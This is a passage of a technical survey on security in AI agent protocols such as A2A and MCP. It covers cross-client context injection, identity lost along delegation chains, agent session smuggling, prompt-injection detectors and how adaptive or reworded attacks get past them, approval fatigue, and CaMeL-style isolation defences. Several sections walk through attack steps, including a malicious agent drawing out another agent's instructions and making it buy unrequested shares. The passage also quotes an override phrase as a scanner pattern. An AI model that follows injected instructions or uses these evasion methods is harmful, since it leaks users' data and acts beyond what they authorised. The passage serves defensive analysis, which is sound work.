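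*AgentRFC* (2026) had already extracted rules from agent protocols' specifications in March and checked formal models built from them, so it is doubtful that, as Lotfi and colleagues say, no earlier study had analysed any single agent protocol at the level of its specification. In June, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) reported that none of five protocols passed all of its 11 checks, though it counts only broken requirements as violations and treats the other failures as missed recommendations or design gaps. *AgentRFC* also warns that protocols can lose security properties when developers combine them. This matters for a billing agent that receives tasks over A2A and carries them out with MCP tools.

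The eleven weaknesses are:

| Stage | Weakness | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises abilities that nobody has checked |
| Discovery | Gap in trust for signing keys | A client accepts a signature made with the wrong party's key |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client enters another client's conversation |
| Execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream keeps sending updates after a client loses access |
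| Execution | Weak integrity for partial results | A result sent in pieces arrives incomplete or altered |
| Execution | Concurrent access | A task changes between a permission check and the action it allows |
| Execution | Unverified update address | An agent posts updates to an address that the client doesn't own |
| Interruption | Growing permissions | A request for permission becomes broader as it passes between agents |
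| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Later agents can't verify who started the task |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another in a ring |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task waits forever |

The researchers also built formal models of skill claims, context injection and identity loss that include A2A's existing protections. Each attack succeeded in its model despite those protections, and failed once they added their proposed fix. The evidence for the other eight weaknesses is the map and the manual review. The researchers have not reproduced the attacks on working agents, which they leave to future work.

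### Entering another client's context

A context groups the tasks that belong to one conversation. As Microsoft (2026) explains, the remote agent creates an identifier called `contextId` at the first exchange, and the client sends it back with later messages. Suppose the billing agent has stored its conversation about Harrow Bikes under such an identifier, and another shop that uses the same payments firm learns it:

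1. The shop logs in with its own valid account and sends a message with the company's `contextId` but no task identifier.
2. The specification allows a client to start a new task in an existing context this way. It requires the billing agent to check who may access a task, but this task is new, and no equivalent rule covers the context.
3. The billing agent answers with the help of the stored conversation, which can reveal the company's customers and earlier approvals.
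4. The shop's message stays in the history and can influence the billing agent's next answer to the company.

The shop would probably have to find the `contextId` in a log, as with MCP's old session identifiers. The attack also works only if the payments firm's developers store conversations by `contextId` without checking the client's identity.

The developer amit-raut had raised this problem in March 2026 in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, a proposed change to A2A's Python development kit. The change would have let developers make the first client that used a context its owner and refuse everyone else. The kit's maintainers replied that the protocol doesn't restrict a context to one user and that the agent's developer decides who may access it. They added that the kit stores no data keyed by `contextId` and that it passes the user's verified identity to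 the developer's code, which can check whether that user is allowed access.

That answer is reasonable for the kit, since several colleagues may need to share a conversation. But the maintainers also corrected what they called "bad patterns" in the project's own sample programs, which suggests developers can easily get this wrong. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the specification make each context private to its creator unless the creator shares it.

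### How identity disappears between hops

A delegation chain is a sequence of agents in which each passes part of a task to the next. Suppose the billing agent can't reverse the Harrow Bikes charge itself and asks an agent at the company's bank to do it. Each agent logs in only to the next one, with its own credentials:

| Hop | Who logs in | What the receiver can verify | Who can keep a credential |
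|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | The employee | Which employee is asking | The host |
| Assistant to billing agent | The assistant | That the company's assistant sent the task | The assistant and the billing agent |
| Billing agent to bank's agent | The billing agent | That the payments firm's agent sent the task | The billing agent and the bank's agent |

The billing agent can name the company and the employee in its message, but the bank's agent has no way to verify that information. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* describes networks in which each coordinating agent creates new context and task identifiers for the requests it receives, so the identifiers don't link one request to the next. An investigator would need records from both the payments firm and the bank to match the employee's request with the reversed charge.

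The problem becomes more serious if the bank's agent needs the company's permission and pauses its task in the "authorization required" state. The billing agent then pauses its own task the same way, and the assistant asks the employee to approve access to the bank account. To the employee, the request appears to come from the assistant. A2A has no standard field for the agent that first asked for permission, or for the number of agents in between.

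The employee logs in at the bank and approves. The bank's login service doesn't receive the chain's history either, so it can't check whether the request makes sense. The credential from this approval then has to reach the bank's agent. Ghumare explains that it should travel outside the A2A messages, over a channel the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent inside them. But the assistant may be unable to identify the requesting agent. If it gives the credential to the billing agent instead, the billing agent can keep a copy and use it until the credential expires.

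Some software puts the credential inside the message anyway. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for the older version 0.3.0, looks for the additional access token in the message body. With this arrangement, a dishonest billing agent could pause the task, claim that a bank needed access, and collect the token itself, even if no third agent existed.

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss to the A2A maintainers and proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee responded and is working with the researchers on the specification, but the paper doesn't describe the committee's position.

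A working draft of the specification contains new rules on permissions obtained during a task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that develops identity software for agents, described them in August without linking them to the researchers' report. Under the draft, an agent must not treat the pause itself as permission to do anything, or assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. These rules make it harder for a permission to expand, but they don't identify who started the chain. The draft explicitly leaves a permission's scope, format, duration and cancellation to the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an extension.

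### Instructions that pass from agent to agent

The billing agent's questions and results enter the assistant's model as text, so they can carry an indirect prompt injection just as a ticket can. Even an honest payments firm can pass one on. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a payment reference, and the billing agent reads it, follows it and asks the assistant for ten unrelated customer records "to match the charge". The assistant receives a plausible request from a contracted partner, with nothing to show that a stranger's instruction prompted it.

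An injection doesn't always spread this way, because each model has to follow or repeat the instruction, and a short summary may leave it out. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages. WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* describes a demonstration by Johann Rehberger in September 2025, in which a compromised GitHub Copilot agent wrote harmful instructions into the configuration files of Claude Code, another coding agent. Claude Code loaded them when it next started and ran the attacker's code.

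Unlike a hidden paragraph, a hostile remote agent can also adapt to each reply. Unit 42 demonstrated this in October 2025 and called the attack "agent session smuggling". The researchers connected a financial assistant, the client agent, to a malicious research assistant. In both experiments, the user asked for market news, and the research assistant inserted extra messages during the task before delivering the news as expected.

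In the first experiment, the extra messages looked like harmless requests for clarification, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its standing instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. This exchange produced all 17 log entries between the original request and the final answer. In the second experiment, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. This attack assumes that the attacker already knows which tools the client has, but the first experiment shows one way to find out.

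The researchers could see the extra messages because they used a developer's interface. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news summary. Unit 42 reports no success rate and had not seen criminals use the attack. It doesn't consider the attack a flaw in A2A, since the same attack could happen over any protocol that supports long conversations between agents.

Unit 42's claim that the same attack isn't possible in MCP is too strong. Unit 42 bases it on MCP servers that handle each call separately and don't use a model, but an MCP server can contain a whole agent, which can change its replies from one call to the next.

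Unit 42 recommends that the client compare each incoming instruction with the user's original request and end the conversation if it drifts off topic. This check might have stopped the share purchase. It would be less useful against a question such as "Which investments does the user hold?", because the question is relevant to a market briefing even though the answer may reveal more than the research assistant needs. *ConVerse*, by Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, presents a benchmark for conversations between personal assistants and outside services, and over two-thirds of its 864 attacks concern privacy.

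### Stalled tasks, loops and relayed attacks

*A2ASecBench* measured four further attacks that occur after the client has chosen an agent. Li and colleagues ran them on the A2A project's sample system, using the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. All four succeeded in 100% of trials in travel, healthcare and finance. The researchers then added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a program that filters a model's inputs and outputs.

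| Attack | What happens | Success with the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Half-open task flooding | The attacker starts many tasks that need more input and never answers | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | A request makes agents send work back and forth without finishing | 66–73% |
| Agent-side request forgery | A file address in a task leads the remote agent to fetch data from its own internal network | 23–48% |
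| Artifact-triggered script injection | A malicious agent hides a script in its result for the user's browser to run | 91–94% |

The first two attacks match the missing timeout and circular delegation that Lotfi and colleagues found in the specification. Much of the damage is preventable if the client limits how often agents can delegate a task and the remote agent closes unanswered tasks. Li and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of paused tasks per client, so one attacker can't use up everyone's capacity.

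In the other two attacks, the host is a confused deputy that carries the attack between parties that never communicate directly. Request forgery passes from a user to a remote agent, and script injection passes from a remote agent to a user. Li and colleagues counted a script injection as successful when the client agent received the result with the test script still in it, whether or not a browser would have run it, so the test shows only that nothing removed the script on the way.

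The guardrail's position probably explains some of its poor results. The researchers placed it between the user and the system, where it could catch an internal address in a user's request but couldn't inspect messages between agents. A filter at each agent connection might do better. The system under test was a sample program, so the attacks' 100% success rates are a poor guide to products with their own limits. However, the attacks also worked outside A2A. Three of the four succeeded every time in a system built with LangGraph, a library for connecting agents, and all four did with ANP, another protocol.

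### Addresses for push notifications

According to Ghumare, if the assistant gives the billing agent a web address for updates, the billing agent posts to that address everything it would otherwise have sent over an open connection. For the refund, this could include the customer's name and the final statement.

A hostile client can register an address inside the payments firm's network and make the billing agent send requests there, which is another case of server-side request forgery. Cybersecurity Notes, a summary of A2A's official guidance, makes the server responsible for checking for this. But blocking internal addresses doesn't prove that the client owns the address it gave. A client could give the address of an unrelated company's website and start thousands of tasks, and the billing agent would flood that website with updates.

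Someone who learns the assistant's update address could also send it a forged message saying that the refund is complete. To prevent this, the client can include a secret token when it registers the address, and accept only updates that contain the token. Ghumare recommends a different token for each registration, so that one leak doesn't affect other tasks. Clients can also ask for a standard login header, but the developer wondr-wclabs's proposal to add support for this to the Python kit, *feat: add auth header to push notifications*, was still open in June 2026.

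A2A's maintainers have resisted a general ban on internal addresses. amit-raut also wanted the kit to reject Agent Cards that point to internal addresses, but the maintainers replied that a company may run its own agents on an internal network. The kit can offer a check, but each developer has to decide which addresses to allow.

### Permissions that follow the task

Most proposals for preserving identity build on token exchange, an OAuth standard that lets an agent trade one access token for another. Before the billing agent contacts the bank's agent, it presents the token it received from the assistant to an authorization server. The server returns a new token, which might contain:

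```
{"sub": "employee-2207",
 "aud": "https://disputes.bank.example",
 "act": {"sub": "billing-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "company-assistant"}},
 "scope": "refund:charge-5512",
 "exp": 1791374400}
```

The outer `act` field names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent before it. The bank's agent can therefore verify that the billing agent is working for this employee, on a task that came through the company assistant.

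This is much easier within one company than between three. NHIMG's *Multi hop agent delegation chains expose the next identity gap* treats each crossing between organisations as a separate trust relationship that needs its own checks. The IETF draft *Identity Continuation Assertion* (2026) supports several hops if all the services trust the same identity provider, but the company, the payments firm and the bank may not share one. The token also lists only agents that took part in an exchange. If the billing agent emails the customer's details to a subcontractor, nobody requests a token, so the record doesn't change.

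Each agent can also pass on narrower permissions than it holds. The assistant might be allowed to handle all the company's refunds but give the billing agent permission only for the Harrow Bikes charge. *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (Diaconu, 2026) proposes that a later agent never receive broader permissions than the one before it. IETF's *Identity Propagation Context* (2026) adds a limit on the length of the chain and a rule that no permission outlasts the one it came from. Cancelling a permission would also cancel those derived from it. Lotfi and colleagues recommend tying each token to a cryptographic key held by the agent that needs it, so that an agent in the middle can't use a copy.

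Narrow permissions reduce what a dishonest agent can reach, but the billing agent can still misuse the access it needs for the job, for example by copying Harrow Bikes' payment record after reading it once. A2A also makes narrow permissions difficult to enforce from outside the remote agent. As AGNTCY points out, a request has no field for the skill or action the client wants, so the remote agent must infer it from the text. A gateway can't easily compare that text with a permission such as `refund:charge-5512`. An extension could let the client declare the action, provided the remote agent treats the declaration only as a limit and still applies its own rules. Neither this extension nor a standard token tied to one A2A task exists yet.

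The remote agent runs the checks on who owns a context, so the client has to trust that those checks exist. The company could test the billing agent by using two of its own accounts and trying to enter one account's conversation from the other. If it gets in, the agent is unsafe. Even if it can't, the agent may still mix clients' data elsewhere, for example in a shared memory that doesn't use `contextId`.

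Signed records can at least show what the parties agreed. Under IETF's *OAuth Chain Delegation* (2026), the delegating agent proposes the terms, and an authorization server checks and signs them. The access token then carries the signed record. If the billing agent refunds the wrong charge, the company can prove which one it authorised. But the record is made before the work begins, so it can't show what the agent did. The payments firm could also sign its refund statement, which would stop it from later denying that it made the statement, but the statement could still be false.

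The company can check the refund by asking Harrow Bikes whether the money arrived, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the billing agent kept a copy of the customer's details.

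## Can scanners, filters and approval prompts stop hostile content?

A security product can act only on what passes through it. A scanner that checks only tool descriptions will miss an attack in a customer's ticket, and a filter on ticket text can't stop a local package from copying emails. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system best placed to stop them.

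They gave each attack a primary defence, the earliest point where someone has enough information and authority to prevent it, and a secondary defence that limits the damage if prevention fails. For a rug pull, the primary defence is the review before approval, and the secondary defence is the host, which has to catch the change made after approval.

The researchers then judged which of the 49 attacks each of 13 defence products could address. The last column shows the highest share that any one product covers.

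| Layer | Who controls it for the company assistant | An attack assigned to it | Best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's developer | Prompt injection | 44% |
| Host | The maker of the assistant | Control-flow hijacking | 38% |
| Client | The maker of the MCP client software | The `mcp-remote` flaw | 36% |
| Server | The ticketing vendor | Weak server login | 50% |
| Network | Whoever runs the connections | DNS rebinding | 50% |
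| Registry and supply chain | Directories and package publishers | Tool poisoning | 100% |

These percentages are judgements about what a product could do, not measured detection rates, and some conflict with the paper's own details. ToolHive, which manages the installation of MCP servers, gets 100% for the registry layer, yet the attack-by-attack list doesn't show it as stopping tool poisoning. MCIP-Guardian gets 0% for that layer but is shown as stopping tool poisoning. The paper's assignment of responsibilities is more useful than its scores.

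Rostamzadeh and colleagues conclude that protection is thin at the host, the network and the supply chain. Their supply-chain claim doesn't fit their own 100% figure, but the gap at the host looks real. None of the 13 products covers control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text redirects a series of tool calls. Shen and colleagues, who make a competing tool, found that existing tools judge one description or call at a time, so they can miss thefts that combine several permitted calls.

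### How detectors recognise an attack

**Description scanners** read a server's tool names, descriptions and schemas before the employee uses them. The simplest ones search for fixed patterns, such as the path of a credentials file or a phrase like "ignore earlier instructions". They are fast and can show which words triggered the alarm, but an attacker can get past them by rewording the instruction.

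**Run-time classifiers** check text as it arrives, so they can examine a ticket as well as a tool description. A classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each text, and the host blocks anything above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine tickets.

**Model judges**, like the one SECCARD uses for Agent Cards, are larger language models that are given the text and a question such as "Is this tool description safe?" They can take a passage's meaning into account, but they are slower and cost more, and the attacker's text may influence their answer.

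**Training the assistant's own model** needs no separate filter. Developers give the model examples in which a document contains an instruction that competes with the user's request, and they train it to follow the user. The model should learn to rank the company's standing instructions and the employee's request above anything in a ticket. But if it ignores a hostile ticket without reporting it, the company may never learn of the attack.

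Tool descriptions are especially hard to classify because honest ones also contain instructions. *Log-To-Leak* (2026) notes that they often tell an agent when and how to call a tool. "Check the customer's identity before issuing a refund" is good advice from the billing system, but a hostile server could use the same wording to collect identity documents. In the paper's tests, a general-purpose model asked to audit the descriptions failed to reject most of the malicious ones.

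### How well MCP detectors perform

*MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines three of these methods. It checks text against fixed patterns, passes the remaining text to a trained classifier, and can then use a model as a judge. If the model's judgment is inconclusive, the system uses the classifier's score.

The test used 20% of a collection of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 harmless tool descriptions, and the other 80% was used to train the classifier. The reported figures imply that the test contained 432 attacks and 621 harmless descriptions, and the false-alarm rates below are based on those counts.

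| System | Attacks caught | Harmless descriptions flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Guard, patterns only | 38.9% | 0.6% | 2 ms |
| MCP-Guard, patterns and classifier | 94.0% | 2.7% | 49 ms |
| MCP-Guard, all stages with GPT-4o-mini | 99.5% | 6.4% | 506 ms |
| MCP-Scan | 85.6% | 0.2% | 613 ms |
| MCP-Shield | 93.5% | About 74% | 6,212 ms |

The model judge is supposed to reduce false alarms, but here it raised them from 17 to 40 while catching 24 more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on where a company uses it. If the company checks 200 tools before approval, a 6.4% false-alarm rate means about 13 false alarms, which someone can review in an afternoon. If it checks 2,000 tool results a day at that rate, employees would face about 128 daily.

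The comparison also favours MCP-Guard because its classifier trained on the same collection of attacks. The test set was fixed, so the attacker could not revise an attack after MCP-Guard caught it.

A second system shows how much a detector's false-positive rate can depend on what counts as an alarm. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own filter, CASCADE. It uses fixed rules and compares each text with 565 reference texts, then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person. On 5,000 samples, the false-positive rate was 1.51% counting only blocked requests and 11.70% counting referrals too.

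CASCADE referred 68.5% of the samples to a person. Most of the samples were attacks, so a company wouldn't necessarily have to review that share of its ordinary traffic. The paper's figures imply that CASCADE referred about one in ten harmless requests and over nine in ten attacks. It therefore detected suspicious text well but usually left the decision to a person. An optional local model turned 1,492 referrals into blocks and took 2.5 seconds for each request it reviewed.

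MindGuard examines which parts of its input a model attends to when it plans a tool call. According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, it caught 91.2% of attacks with 0.9% false positives at the threshold its developers preferred, but a looser threshold raised false positives to 38.9%. It needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't install MindGuard itself.

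### MCPSecBench

Results can be much worse in working applications. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025; results from the February 2026 revision) tested 17 types of attack on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and Cursor with its default settings.

The researchers added two run-time protections. MCIP-Guardian checks whether each flow of information suits its context, and Firewalled Agentic Networks (FAN) is designed for agents in general. They tested both on 11 types of attack, each chosen because at least one of the two had shown some ability to detect it. They ran every attack 15 times on each host.

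On average, MCIP-Guardian stopped 17.9% of attacks and FAN stopped 28.9%. FAN doesn't cover two of the eleven attack types, and its average counts those as 0%. Across the nine it does cover, it averaged about 35%. Both did best on indirect prompt injection, where MCIP-Guardian stopped 55.6% of attacks and FAN stopped 64.4%. MCIP-Guardian stopped only 4.4% of tool poisoning attacks.

The results also varied from host to host. MCIP-Guardian reduced successful data theft on Claude Desktop from 100% to zero, but made no difference on Cursor. Some attacks succeeded more often with protection enabled. On the OpenAI host, for example, the success rate of tool shadowing rose from 53.3% to 86.7% with MCIP-Guardian. With only 15 runs, chance may explain part of that increase, but a company can't assume that a filter tested in one host will work equally well in another.

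Yang and colleagues think the protections work partly by helping the host's model detect attacks, not only by blocking them from outside. If so, the same filter could perform differently with another model. MCIP-Guardian also raised the cost of a test round from $0.41 to $0.76 on Claude Desktop and from $0.11 to $0.46 on Cursor, while FAN added little to the cost.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set can make a detector look better than it is, because real attackers change their text when an attempt fails. Accidental features of a test can also help the detector. In CASCADE's test, 65.6% of the samples were texts inside one of five standard templates, and the template alone revealed whether the sample was an attack, a clue that a real attacker wouldn't supply. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without templates, the templates raised detection from 86.0%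 to 98.0% and reduced false positives from 21.2% to 3.2%.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks generate candidate texts, score how well each one works, then keep and revise the promising ones. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

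Four of the defences were injection detectors. The search attack succeeded over 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, such as a supposed company policy requiring an extra step. A detector strict enough to block these would also block many genuine instructions.

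Training the model didn't solve the problem either. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions in data, had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed benchmark and 96% under the search attack. The best recent models resist far more injections than MetaSecAlign, but a low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is weak evidence of how a model will respond to attacks designed for it.

These attacks were more powerful than those many companies will face. The attacker had a large computing budget and, when attacking detectors, saw the confidence score after each attempt. Someone who sends tickets to the company may learn only whether the attack worked. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to defeat it.

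*Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tested automatically optimised attacks, including some on MCPTox, the tool-poisoning benchmark. Snyk's scanner flagged 42.7% of the attacks produced by one method and 34.7% of those from two others. Detectors did much better against attacks written from templates, catching at least 96% when the results of several detectors were combined.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that rewriting known injections let almost all of them pass two widely used classifiers, Prompt-Guard-2 and ProtectAI-v2. Rewriting also weakened the attacks: once they reached the target model, the originals succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the rewrites that worked best against Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those aimed at ProtectAI-v2.

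### What 50 attempts can do

Suppose a filter lets 5% of hostile tickets through and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of getting one through.

But attempts are often not independent. If the filter always gives the same text the same score, an attacker who sends one blocked ticket 50 times will fail 50 times. Slightly reworded copies may also fail together, which would make the true chance much lower than 92%. An attacker who learns from each rejection may have a higher chance. The company can lower the chance by blocking an account after its first suspicious ticket.

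A second filter may add little protection if it was trained on examples similar to the first filter's, because the two will tend to miss similar attacks. If each filter misses 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks will get past both. With overlapping mistakes, the figure may be much closer to 5%. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

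To succeed, an injection must get past the filter, and the assistant's model must then follow the instruction. If the filter lets through 5% of attempts and the model follows 2% of those, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. Fifty independent attempts would then have about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Multiplying the two rates is unreliable if they were measured on different sets of attacks, because the text that gets through the filter may be unusually persuasive or, as in *Confidently Wrong*, less persuasive.

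### What the employee sees before approving a call

Human approval gives the company a check that doesn't depend on a classifier. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification recommended that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that clients show the call's inputs before sending them. This check works only if the employee can recognise a harmful call.

In the shadowing example, the currency converter's description led the assistant to send an outside address a copy of its reply to Harrow Bikes. An approval prompt that says "Send reply to Harrow Bikes?" is accurate but omits the outside address. If the assistant's model writes the prompt's summary, the hostile description may influence that too. Attacks that alter a tool call's arguments, the most successful kind in MCPTox, are therefore easy to miss.

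Huang and colleagues rated the visibility of a tool call's arguments in seven applications. They rated it high in Cline, partial in Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code, and low in Cursor and Langflow. Even Cline's rating is generous, because users had to scroll sideways to read long values, and the file-reading attack relied on this to hide stolen credentials.

A prompt that shows everything may make the employee read several hundred words for each routine call. A better prompt would put the recipients, destinations and amounts first and let the employee open the full text. It could also show that the company has never sent anything to this address before. Even then, an employee who doesn't know Harrow Bikes' staff may assume that the extra address belongs to its accountant.

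An OAuth consent screen usually appears when an employee connects a service, while approval prompts can interrupt every task. People may start to approve the prompts automatically, which researchers call approval fatigue. Huang and colleagues include it in their account of the attack, but they assumed it occurs and didn't measure it. Both this and Invariant Labs' remark about "Always Allow" are plausible, but a company can't use them to estimate how often its own employees would approve a harmful call.

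Fatigue is likely when almost every prompt is legitimate. If an employee sees 40 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, they will see a harmful one about once every 25 working days, after approving almost 1,000 legitimate ones. The company could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a safe test call that employees ought to refuse, and recording how many approve it and how long they take to decide.

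Filters can make fatigue worse if they send too many uncertain cases to employees. CASCADE wrongly flags about one in ten harmless requests. At that rate, an assistant that makes 200 harmless calls a day would generate about 20 unnecessary reviews. The company could reduce that number by approving ticket searches automatically and reserving prompts for actions such as refunds or messages to new recipients. An attacker could still misuse the searches, but employees would have more time to examine the actions that could do the most harm.

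### Why use a detector that attackers can beat?

Defenders of these products can argue that they are useful even if they miss some attacks, because many attackers lack the time or skill to develop new texts and so reuse known ones. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors can block some of these attacks and are fairly easy to deploy, but consider them only a limited part of a wider defence.

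Detection also makes a more careful attack harder. Reducing a filter's miss rate from 5% to 1% means an attacker needs 69 independent attempts instead of 14 for a better than even chance of getting one through. If the company also closes each account after a suspicious ticket, the attacker may need 69 accounts. Rewriting an injection to avoid detection can also weaken it, as *Confidently Wrong* showed.

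This argument is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download some classifiers, run thousands of attempts on their own computer, and send the company only the version that works. Keeping a defence's details secret helps, but perhaps not much. Against MELON, which checks for injections by running the model a second time with a different request, an automated attack without knowledge of the method succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used full knowledge of it.

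A flagged ticket can still be useful evidence. Investigators may learn from it which account sent it, when the attack began and what the attacker wanted the assistant to do. They can then search older tickets for similar text and check what the assistant did after reading them. This works best if the company keeps each ticket's original text and filter score, even when the filter lets the ticket through.

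Many applications didn't record enough for such an investigation when Huang and colleagues tested them in November 2025. Cline kept full logs that users could open, while Claude Desktop and Continue kept partial ones. The researchers found no usable logs in Cursor or Langflow and couldn't determine what Gemini CLI and Claude Code recorded. If a log includes the tool's name but not its arguments, an investigator can see that the assistant replied to Harrow Bikes but not who else received the message.

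## Can a system stay safe when its model has been misled?

Detectors miss some attacks and employees approve some harmful calls, so other defences assume that hostile text will reach a model and that the model will follow it. They limit what the rest of the program can do next, much as a sandbox confines a tool server whether or not its code is malicious.

### How CaMeL handles a hostile ticket

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023 that gives an agent two models. The privileged model writes the plan and sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. The quarantined model reads untrusted data but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

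Suppose the employee asks the company assistant to send Harrow Bikes its payment history, using the address in Harrow's latest ticket. The ticket has a hidden paragraph containing an attacker's address and a request for every customer's records.

1. The privileged model reads the employee's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the ticket.

```
ticket  = latest_ticket(customer="Harrow Bikes")
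address = ask_quarantined("Which address does the customer give?", ticket)
history = payment_history(customer="Harrow Bikes")
send_email(to=address, body=history)
```

2. The interpreter fetches the ticket and stores it in a variable. It tags the variable with the ticket's source and the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket, believes the hidden paragraph and returns the attacker's address. It can't add a step to the program, so nothing happens in response to the request for every customer's records.
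4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the ticket. It then fetches the payment history, which only the company's staff and Harrow Bikes' registered contacts may read.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the company's policy for `send_email`, a small function that examines the call and its tags and returns "allow" or "deny". This policy requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the message. The attacker isn't one, so the interpreter refuses the call.

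The fixed plan prevented a new action, and the tags caught a false value in a planned one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL added the tags because separating the two models doesn't prevent attacks that insert false values. The same policy would also stop the system from sending the history to Harrow Bikes' new accountant until someone registered the accountant's address.

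CaMeL can't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are true. A ticket could make the model misreport a complaint. If the plan contains a condition such as "if the customer was charged twice", the ticket can also influence which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026).

CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, because the privileged model needs them to write the plan. With MCP, a poisoned description from the currency converter would go straight to the model that CaMeL is supposed to protect. A company that uses CaMeL still has to review tool descriptions and check them for changes.

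### The cost in completed tasks

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 tasks. It blocked at least 17 harmless plans, and many of the other failures came from plans that wouldn't have completed the task anyway. The comparison didn't include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would have completed without CaMeL.

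Peters-Gill and colleagues did make that comparison, on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialist agents. Giving every agent CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average drop for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

These figures probably understate the full loss of usefulness, because the researchers measured only the effect of making the plan in advance. They set no policies on data, and policies like the one for `send_email` would block more tasks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped develop CaMeL.

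Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing one, so the researchers had to add each result's format to the tool descriptions. MCP servers can provide this format in an output schema. According to Model Context Protocol, the schema has been able to describe any JSON value since July's revision.

### When one protected agent instructs another

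CaMeL's protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinating agent kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary, with the hidden instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, and its privileged model added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The same thing could happen if the company assistant pasted a ticket into a task for the billing agent, even if both agents used CaMeL.

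Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into instructions, which the interpreter keeps free of any text from tool results, and data, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. The data keeps its tags, so the receiving agent can apply the same policies.

The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model and setting:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
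|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With CaMeL running on each agent, every successful attack used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lost an average of 3.2 points more than ordinary CaMeL.

The benchmark is a poor measure of how much CaMeL helps the newest models, because its attacks rarely worked on them even without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on it but did much worse in Gray Swan's tests, so the 0% doesn't show that the model resists injections in general. The better argument for CaMeL is that the privileged model can't follow instructions in text it never receives, however persuasive that text is.

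CaMeLoT, from Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of possible steps and tests it against rules about their order, such as "get approval before isolating a computer" or "resolve or escalate every ticket you open". CaMeL checks one call at a time and can't easily express such rules. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model how, so that the model can write a new plan. In a test on security incidents, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. But the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result mainly shows that CaMeLoT supports more kinds of rule.

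### One rule for secrecy and one for integrity

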